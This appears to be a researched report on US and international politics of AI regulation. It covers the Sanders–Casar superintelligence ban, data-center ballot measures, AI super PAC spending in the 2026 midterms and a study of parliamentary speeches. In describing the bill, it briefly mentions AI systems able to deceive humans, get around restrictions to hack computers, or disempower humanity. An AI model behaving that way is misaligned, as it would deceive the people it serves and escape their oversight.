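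In March 2026 a coalition convened by the institute published a longer Pro-Human AI Declaration with 30 demands. Church leaders, union representatives and progressive organizers took part in the discussions alongside Beck and other conservatives, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). The main demand was again a ban on superintelligence with the same two conditions.

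The institute also held the September conference, the Pro-Human Assembly. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) reports that Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, drew loud applause when he called for banning AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Sanders told AI executives to stop pouring money into super PACs. But short speeches by other House members showed how divided Congress was about regulation, and Janssen thought it was unclear what action would follow.

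### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Eight days later, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which specifies most of what the statement had left open. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI, and create a cabinet department to regulate later AI development.

The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The first sets a much lower bar than the 2025 statement did, because an AI system could meet it by equaling an ordinary person at many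 tasks, without outperforming everybody at nearly everything.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025. The pause would start immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had written clear rules. A future president who disliked the law could therefore prolong the pause by leaving jobs vacant, or end it early by having the department write weak rules.

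After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

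The bill's strictest provision would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release credited current models with two of these characteristics: automating research and getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

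Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes most regulation, but its reading of this provision is hard to rebut. If current frontier models already have a forbidden trait, they would remain illegal after the pause ends. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause smaller systems, but a ban on precursors would probably keep the most capable models off the market permanently.

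Sanders and Casar announced the bill without a Republican partner. Six weeks before the midterm elections, Sanders urged candidates to "start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

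Some potential allies did not fully support the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized AI companies for years, wants a federal AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But in Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he opposed a permanent ban by one country acting alone. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit" but asked for a more measured approach. He once worked for FreedomWorks, which later lobbied for the Amash amendment on surveillance. The bill would need supporters like him to become more than a progressive cause.

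In November Casar began promoting a "skinny bill" that he thought might win Republican votes. It would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

### Why each side objects

The progressive case against AI companies is mainly about power and work. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promised to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. Casar has urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with workers against an industry that will make "a few billionaires into trillionaires" (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). On this view, loss of control is the worst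 example of a familiar problem, in which rich companies take risks and everyone else suffers the consequences.

Populist conservatives also attack Big Tech, but they talk more about human dignity, children and the nation. Senator Josh Hawley told a conference of nationalist conservatives in 2025 that the transhumanist ambitions of AI's leaders were incompatible with America's founding belief in the worth of ordinary people, which he traced to Christianity. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) describes two bills Hawley has written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, one to protect children from chatbots and another to set up a federal program to evaluate advanced AI.

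Religious leaders' reasons overlap with those of both camps. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the 2025 statement. In May of that year, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in favor of AI tools that help cure diseases but against autonomous machines smarter than people. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that their field lacked institutions, especially international ones, to put known ethical principles into practice, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). Conservative Catholics who trust both the Pope and Trump get conflicting advice, because Trump had told the United Nations a month earlier that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

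### Where the remedies conflict

The two sides disagree most about who should have power over AI once the companies have less of it. Sanders usually wants the federal government to have it. In June 2026 he proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, which could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). The conservative Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) dismissed his superintelligence ban as an excuse for more government control. Not everyone on the right objects to public ownership, since the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but Sanders's tax would take a much larger share of each company.

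Sanders's proposals also work against each other. The fund would pay out more as AI companies grew, so a ban on their best products would shrink it. If Congress created the fund first, every American would have a financial reason to oppose the ban.

Foreign policy divides the alliance too. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate limits with China as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union. Many nationalists distrust both treaties and China, and Bannon has long described the Chinese Communist Party as America's chief enemy. Steinhauser, an exception, called in September for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping.

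Jobs are a less obvious source of conflict. The 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once it was safe and had public support, but a safe system could still replace truck drivers and actors. Union members who joined the coalition to protect their jobs would then have good reason to keep opposing it, while many AI researchers who signed would consider the problem solved.

Like Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill, a proposal for an emergency shutdown power has sponsors from both parties. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against dangerous models.

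| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal evaluation of advanced AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Power to order a shutdown |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Halt to construction |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sanders (independent) | Half of large AI companies' stock |
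| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban, pause and new department |

The bills with a Republican sponsor give the government a specific power to test or stop a dangerous model, but they don't change ownership or stop the industry from building. Five bills are a small sample, and a sponsor risks little by signing a bill that may never get a vote. Still, no Republican has yet joined the Sanders–Casar version of a ban, even though Bannon signed a call for one. The left and right can join in an ends-against-the-middle vote against something, as they did on NSA surveillance, without being able to write a law of their own.

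### Data centers on the ballot

Voters could oppose data centers locally without anyone having to write a national law. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. Nearly 20 of these measures were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Gage sees the results as a victory for left-wing and pro-Trump populists over the technology industry. That is plausible, since many places with different politics voted the same way. But ballot measures are most likely where a project has already angered people, so the 41 communities are not a representative sample of the country. The totals also do not show how Democrats and Republicans voted within each town. Precinct results or surveys of local voters could show that.

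Opponents of a data center could also form a coalition to block it without agreeing on anything else. A farmer who wanted to protect land, a parent worried about electricity bills and a socialist who disliked Amazon could all vote against it. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, objections that don't depend on what the computers are used for.

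Sanders has tried hard to connect data centers with AI risk. In March he introduced a Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quoted the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, along with remarks by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic about slowing down. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders and Bannon's shared opposition to data centers as an early sign of a wider realignment on AI.

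Opposition to data centers also has a practical connection to concern about AI risk, because developers train frontier models in data centers and a national halt to construction would slow AI development. Forty local refusals will slow it much less, because companies can usually build in the next county. Someone who joins a campaign against a data center may also meet AI safety advocates, learn their arguments and come to distrust the companies for more than one reason. Zaller's work suggests that this person would be open to such cues if she had no earlier view of AI risk.

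The evidence that the two concerns are separate is stronger so far. Companies can address worries about electricity bills without making AI safer. Microsoft, for example, promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise other customers' rates. Trump's December 2025 order also separated the issues, proposing to leave most data-center rules to the states while overriding their laws on catastrophic risk. That concession suggests officials did not think the same voters cared equally about both.

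Environmental worries might even split the coalition. In a poll that Cappelletti describes, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, and Democrats accounted for much of the increase. A campaign based on climate arguments could become another Democratic cause and lose the conservatives who had joined it over land and electricity prices.

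Election results cannot show whether opposition to data centers carries over into worry about AI risk. Republicans backed by AI safety donors mostly lost on the day the data-center measures succeeded, but Republicans in general did badly that day. Better evidence would come from surveying the same people about loss of control of AI before and after a data-center dispute in their town, and comparing them with people in similar towns that had no dispute. If worry rose more in the towns with disputes, opposition would be carrying over.

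### The statement against Anthropic

Two weeks after the election, an even odder alliance formed against Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause development unilaterally if necessary.

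The signers ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They included Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, psychologist Steven Pinker and computer scientist Judea Pearl. By November 24, the Center for AI Safety had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

An accelerationist and a safety researcher can agree that Anthropic's warnings do not match its conduct, but they presumably want it to resolve the mismatch in opposite ways. Anthropic could stop trying to build self-improving AI and restore its promise to pause, which would please the safety researcher but make the company even more objectionable to the accelerationist. Or it could stop warning about self-improving AI and drop its support for regulation, which would please the accelerationist and alarm the researcher.

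The attack also complicates the politics of AI safety, because Anthropic is a major funder of the campaign network supporting candidates who favor stricter AI rules. If Anthropic's reputation suffers, those candidates may have to explain their ties to the company as well as their policies. That would help accelerationists, whether or not Anthropic became any safer.

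## Voters and campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Anthropic was already heavily involved in electoral politics when its critics released their statement. In the 2026 midterms, groups favoring light AI rules and groups favoring strict ones spent more than $70 million on congressional races. Much of the money came from AI investors, executives and employees, and Anthropic funded a nonprofit on the stricter side. Most of the voters these groups were competing for already wanted more AI regulation, but few chose a candidate because of that issue.

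### Worry, regulation and trust

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In 2023, 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were. By June 2025, the figures were 51% and 50%, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

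Trump had returned to office by June 2025 and was courting technology executives, so some Republicans may have followed his lead in seeing AI as good for the country. Pew's percentages are consistent with that, but an ordinary poll like Pew's can't show whether worried Republicans changed their minds or left the party.

The equal percentages also may not reflect lasting agreement between the parties. Republican worry was falling while Democratic worry was rising, and Pew may have asked at about the time the two levels crossed. Pew's question covers every kind of worry, from lost jobs to fake videos. In the poll on whether AI threatens the future of humanity, Democrats were seven points more likely than Republicans to agree.

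The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends heavily on what pollsters ask. The last column below shows the Democratic share minus the Republican share, the measure of alignment used in the parallel-worlds experiments.

| Survey and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2023: more concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −0.13 |
| Pew, June 2025: more concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +0.01 |
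| Pew, March 2025: trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | −0.18 |
| Annenberg, spring 2026: government has done too little | 77% | 53% | +0.24 |
| USC, October 2026: government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | +0.18 |

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 2,980 Americans that the University of Southern California (USC) ran for a podcast on AI and data centers. Republican demand for regulation was 15 points higher than in the Annenberg survey from the spring, but different organizations ran the two surveys, and a difference in wording could easily explain the gap. Each survey is still good evidence that majorities in both parties wanted more from the government, and that the Democratic majority was larger.

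People who say the government does "too little" are also judging whoever runs it. A Democrat who dislikes Trump can give that answer without having any particular law in mind. Figures on trust suggest that this affects their answers. In March 2025, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, although Democrats usually favor regulation more. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than their own government, while only a third of Republicans trusted the EU.

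Distrust of big technology companies is more widely shared. In the USC survey, 71% of Americans said they did not trust these companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centers, and 59% said the same of the national government. Most Republicans and most people who used AI every day distrusted the companies.

Some polls found even larger majorities for regulation. *New Polling*, from the advocacy group AIPI, found that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" and only 6% preferred no regulation. Those two options don't distinguish voters who want a few disclosure rules from voters who want licenses, so a candidate could agree with the 81% and still vote against every bill that safety groups like. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that even Leading the Future, the super PAC that favors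 light national rules, says it supports "strong and smart guardrails".

### How much voters cared

Pollsters got very different answers about how much AI mattered to people's votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option", with 1% naming it as what drove their vote (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in another poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #85*).

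Both figures can be right, because a voter who has to name one reason will usually pick something like the cost of living, even if they would call most issues on a list major. Larger shares of voters in the second poll cited government corruption and the cost of living. The poll also combined AI with data centers, so the 56% includes people who were thinking about their electricity bills and had no opinion on frontier models.

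Exit polls show that a shared view can have little effect on party loyalty. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes on data centers. A ballot measure lets Republicans reject a data center without voting for a Democrat.

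Like GM food, AI made many people in both parties uneasy but mattered a great deal to few of them. The difference is that candidates in 2026 campaigned on data centers and spent heavily to make voters associate the issue with a party.

### Which party owns AI

Polls differed on which party voters trusted more on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published in late September, 42% of registered voters thought Democrats would do a better job on AI and 29% thought Republicans would. In a New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans had a small lead.

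Undecided voters explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% gave no opinion on AI, compared with no more than 6% on any of the six other issues. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference between the parties, so 29% in total chose neither party. A pollster who pressed them to choose might get a different result, but Republicans would need to win about three-quarters of them to draw level.

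Wording and sampling can also affect poll results. When a poll asks which party would better handle "AI", voters have to decide which issues that covers. Someone who thinks of competition with China may choose Republicans, and someone who thinks of chatbots and children may choose Democrats. A sample with more Republicans would also reduce the Democratic lead on every issue.

Voters in the Quinnipiac poll wanted Democrats to win the House by 51% to 39%, a 12-point lead, and Democrats led by 13 points on AI. On health care, an issue long associated with Democrats, they led by 24. People with no view of the parties' AI policies may have named the party they already preferred, which would produce a lead on AI of about the size found. The poll is therefore weak evidence that Democrats have an advantage specific to AI.

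Democrats seem to have a clearer advantage on the narrower issue of data centers. Climate Power, a clean-energy advocacy group, published a Hart Research poll in which voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points. The group said neither party had led in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to act on data centers, so it had a reason to publicize this result, but the advertising figures in its memo make a change plausible. Campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers, of which Democrats paid for $234 million and Republicans $71 million.

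Trump helped make the contrast between the parties clear in August, when he wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Republicans in Congress were already closer to his view than Republican voters were. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but the party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

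In Carmines and Stimson's account of how issues become partisan, leaders divide first and the public then notices. By November 2026, both steps had probably happened for data centers. On AI safety, lawmakers had not clearly divided even by Newsweek's measure, which relies partly on public statements because Congress has voted on so few AI bills. The data-center ads were mostly about costs and corruption, so a voter could learn from them which party to trust on electricity prices without learning which party would have frontier models tested before release.

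### Who paid for the campaigns

Four groups did most of the campaigning on AI. Leading the Future and Public First each had one arm per party. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mainly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

| Group | What it wants | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million |
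| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit; employees of AI companies |
| Guardrails Alliance | Strict safety rules and workers' rights | Technology workers and unions of teachers and professors |
| Tomorrow Together | Regulation of AI and data centers | Democratic donors |

The information on donors and amounts comes mainly from Gage, who used federal filings and press reports. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Anna Brockman is married to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

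Leading the Future announced more money than its filings showed. In April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, WYSU (2026) put the total at more than $75 million. The larger figure may include pledges, which donors can withdraw. Greg Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

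Public First is harder to trace because much of its money passes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, and such nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. But between April and June 2026 the nonprofit transferred nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, the network's super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money could have come from other donors or from a gift without that condition. Even a restricted gift helps a campaign indirectly, because it pays for the nonprofit's other work and leaves more unrestricted money for elections.

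In July Axios described the safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising, but they ended up spending more on candidates. By Gage's count, super PACs on the industry's side spent $27.9 million and those favoring stricter rules spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a higher total of $79 million, from a different tracker, and reports that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million at the end.

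Not all donors took the same side on AI regulation as they had on cryptocurrency. Andreessen and Horowitz did, but Chris Larsen, who co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's three main funders in 2024, paid for You Can Push Back, a super PAC that favors AI regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, gave to candidates of both parties who seemed open to taking AI risk seriously. He told Curi that he did not want AI companies to scare politicians into silence as the crypto industry had in 2024.

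### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive AI contest of the year was a Democratic House primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

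Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, whom neither network had spent heavily to elect. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you", according to Fortune (2026).

Leading the Future had beaten Bores, its main target, but it may have gained nothing. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on data centers. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and later advised the Trump White House on AI, wrote in remarks that Encode AI reprinted that it was not "crazy to argue" that the group should have supported Bores.

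Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, thought the attacks had made Bores a serious candidate. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and then came within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks brought Bores attention, but so did Public First's $15 million, so the result doesn't show how much of his support came from a backlash against Leading the Future's ads and how much came from Public First's ads.

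Elsewhere, AI groups used the method that Fairshake had used in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, ads from AI and crypto super PACs rarely mentioned either industry and instead promised that their candidates would fight Trump. Voters therefore learned little from the ads about the candidates' positions on AI.

Both networks mostly backed winners in the primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. But a group can build a record like that by backing candidates who are already likely to win. The race the two networks fought hardest over went to a candidate who rejected both of them.

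### Results in a Democratic wave

Democrats won the House and the Senate on November 3. By the next morning, the Associated Press had counted at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats flipped from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for* (Franzen, 2026). Gage later put the number of flipped House seats at more than 40.

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the New York primary. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

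The exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Estimates of their spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The table covers the candidates Gage names from the two networks and leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
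|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the donor does. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. If voters had rewarded support for AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done clearly better than Leading the Future's. Public First did back the one Republican who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, but Fairshake had also spent $13.5 million against his opponent. With so few candidates, a small advantage for either group's candidates would not show.

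The sides in these races did not always match those in national politics. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. One of Public First's winning Democrats was Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, but he ran in San Francisco, which was certain to elect a Democrat. Public First also supported some of its Republicans only in their primaries, so their defeats in November are a poor test of its ads.

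### The groups that attacked the industry's allies

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could claim the best record of the election. In the general election, Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. Gage reports this as "11 for 11", but both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten different candidates, nine of them Republicans.

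The groups had good reason to choose people who were likely to lose. Suppose that each of the ten had an 85% chance of losing without any attack from an AI group. If the results were independent, the chance that all ten would lose is:

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

So a perfect record would happen about one time in five even if the attacks had no effect. A national wave makes losses more likely to occur together, which raises the chance further. The 85% figure is an illustration, and it is probably too high for Roger Marshall of Kansas, a state that had not elected a Democratic senator since 1932. But he lost on a night when Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and South Carolina, where neither group had attacked the Republican.

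The tenth target was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, so the national swing against Republicans does not explain his defeat. Some Democrats had objected to attacks on members of their party, warning that these attacks could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

Newsweek offers another argument that supporting AI hurt candidates. Of the 15 House Republicans it counted as losing, 13 had scores that marked them as AI boosters. The argument omits the share of boosters among Republicans who won in similar districts. If most Republicans in close races were boosters, most of those who lost would be too, whatever voters thought of AI.

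Mike Rogers's Senate race in Michigan shows how hard the candidates are to classify on AI. He said in September that AI development must slow down. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that promotes AI, still spent about $1 million to help him. He lost to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed.

Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. That fits Buchanan's 1% figure and the way results followed party lines. But a few thousand voters angry about a data center could matter in a close House race, and they would barely show up in a national poll.

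### Crypto's losses

The crypto industry took much larger risks than the AI industry in the general election, and lost more. Fairshake said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost.

The industry did better in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates from the same party can't rely on party loyalty. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it on the winning side. Their losses included $10.3 million spent against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Illinois and then the general election.

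Most of crypto's general-election losses came from one race in Ohio. The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million that crypto and AI groups had spent on the losing side of competitive contests. More than $64 million of that supported Husted and opposed Sherrod Brown. Combining the two industries' spending therefore misrepresents the AI money, most of which was not spent on competitive races in November.

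Brown had a different opponent than when he lost in 2024, and the national mood had changed, so comparing the two races can't isolate the effect of the ads. But politicians who treated that defeat as proof that crypto money could end a career now have a counterexample. Leading the Future was trying to make politicians fear AI money in the same way. According to Stan, Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

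### Whether the election made AI a party issue

The election made data centers a more partisan issue. Democrats campaigned on them in most of the country, and many who won will think the issue helped them, even if they would have won anyway. They also have campaign promises to keep. Climate Power counted nine newly elected Democratic governors who had promised to make data centers use clean energy or pay their own costs.

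Some of the groups campaigning for strict AI rules are also joining the Democratic coalition, and in Karol's account parties begin to change in much this way. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, teachers' unions help to fund it, and a senior member of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Shaunna Thomas, the executive director of Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders disagreed with most Americans on AI and that Democrats should step in "boldly".

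Public First wanted to avoid a partisan divide over AI safety by building support in both parties, but most of the Republicans it named as allies will not be in Congress. Its donors could reasonably conclude that Democrats are a better investment. If they act on that, Republicans will hear less from people worried about AI risk and have fewer reasons to listen to them. The parties could then divide over AI safety even if no voters change sides.

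Leading the Future has an interest in preventing a partisan divide over AI, because a law that overrides state AI rules would need votes from both parties in the Senate. The worst result for the group would be a Democratic Party united against the AI industry. It supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, and says it will keep spending through 2028. It can offer money to Democrats who need it in primaries.

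Republican voters also make a clean split between the parties less likely, since two-thirds of them told USC that the government was doing too little. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, but still lost. The Republicans who survived the Democratic wave mostly hold safe seats, where they are more likely to lose a primary than a general election. There is little evidence yet on how Republican primary voters treat candidates who advocate AI safety rules. In one early case that is encouraging for such candidates, Doug Fiefia, whose frontier AI bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the Utah Senate in June.

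## Party positions on AI outside the United States

The Republican Party includes both technology investors who want AI companies left alone and populists such as Josh Hawley who want to restrain them. In countries with more parties, these groups would usually belong to different ones, which makes their positions easier to tell apart. Populist right parties outside the United States have so far mostly not been among AI's harsher critics, at least when they talk about jobs, although the American pattern would suggest that they should be.

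### Speeches on AI and work in 33 parliaments

The evidence comes from 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, which Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected for *Meeting the Coming Wave*. The dataset covers much of Europe, as well as the United States, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Africa and Taiwan.

Very few of these speeches were about AI and work. The researchers first searched for words related to AI and automation in each language and found 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to select the 5,317 that connected the technology to work. Some made the connection directly, for example by discussing wages or employee monitoring, and others discussed broader subjects such as productivity.

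The model also recorded whether a speaker presented AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and which of four responses the speaker favored: regulating or restricting AI, encouraging and investing in it, training workers, or compensating people who lose out. A speech could count toward more than one response. Chueri and Törnberg did not give the model the speaker's party affiliation, although speakers often reveal it.

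A human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. A second coder agreed with the model 85.8% of the time on 190 speeches chosen partly because they were hard to classify. The labels for threats, opportunities and responses were somewhat less reliable than the labels for topic, but good enough for comparing large groups of speeches.

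The researchers sorted parties into seven families and estimated how likely each family was to use each label. In simplified form, with p as the probability that a speech has a given label, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = year + party family + country + individual party

The country term matters because politicians in Spain and Chile, for instance, talked about threats much more than those in the United States and Canada. Without it, a party family with many speeches from Spain would appear more focused on threats than it is.

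| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, in about 90% of speeches with a clear view | Regulate or restrict |
| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulating and encouraging |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Encourage and invest |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | Opportunity, in at least 80% | Encourage and invest |
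| Radical right | Opportunity, in at least 80% | Encourage and invest |

Party families' positions on AI roughly follow left–right order, but the main division is between the radical left, the only family that clearly prefers restriction, and the rest. Social democrats worry about workers but still mostly want to promote AI. In 2025, for example, Germany's Die Linke called for public limits on how employers use AI, while a British Labour speaker admitted that AI would displace workers and offered them free training.

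The radical right's enthusiasm is surprising, because earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for it. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that these parties find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about rights at work. As a group, they show no sign of opposing AI as Steve Bannon does. But the sample averages only about 20 speeches per party family in each country, so an average could easily hide one or two radical-right parties that are hostile to AI.

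Compensation made up only 2.3% of the responses, compared with 55.2% for encouragement and investment, 21.8% for regulation and 20.6% for training. Many political scientists had expected automation to produce arguments about benefits for people who lost their jobs. Politicians are instead arguing about whether to speed AI up or restrain it, which seems similar to the dispute between pro-innovation and precautionary coalitions.

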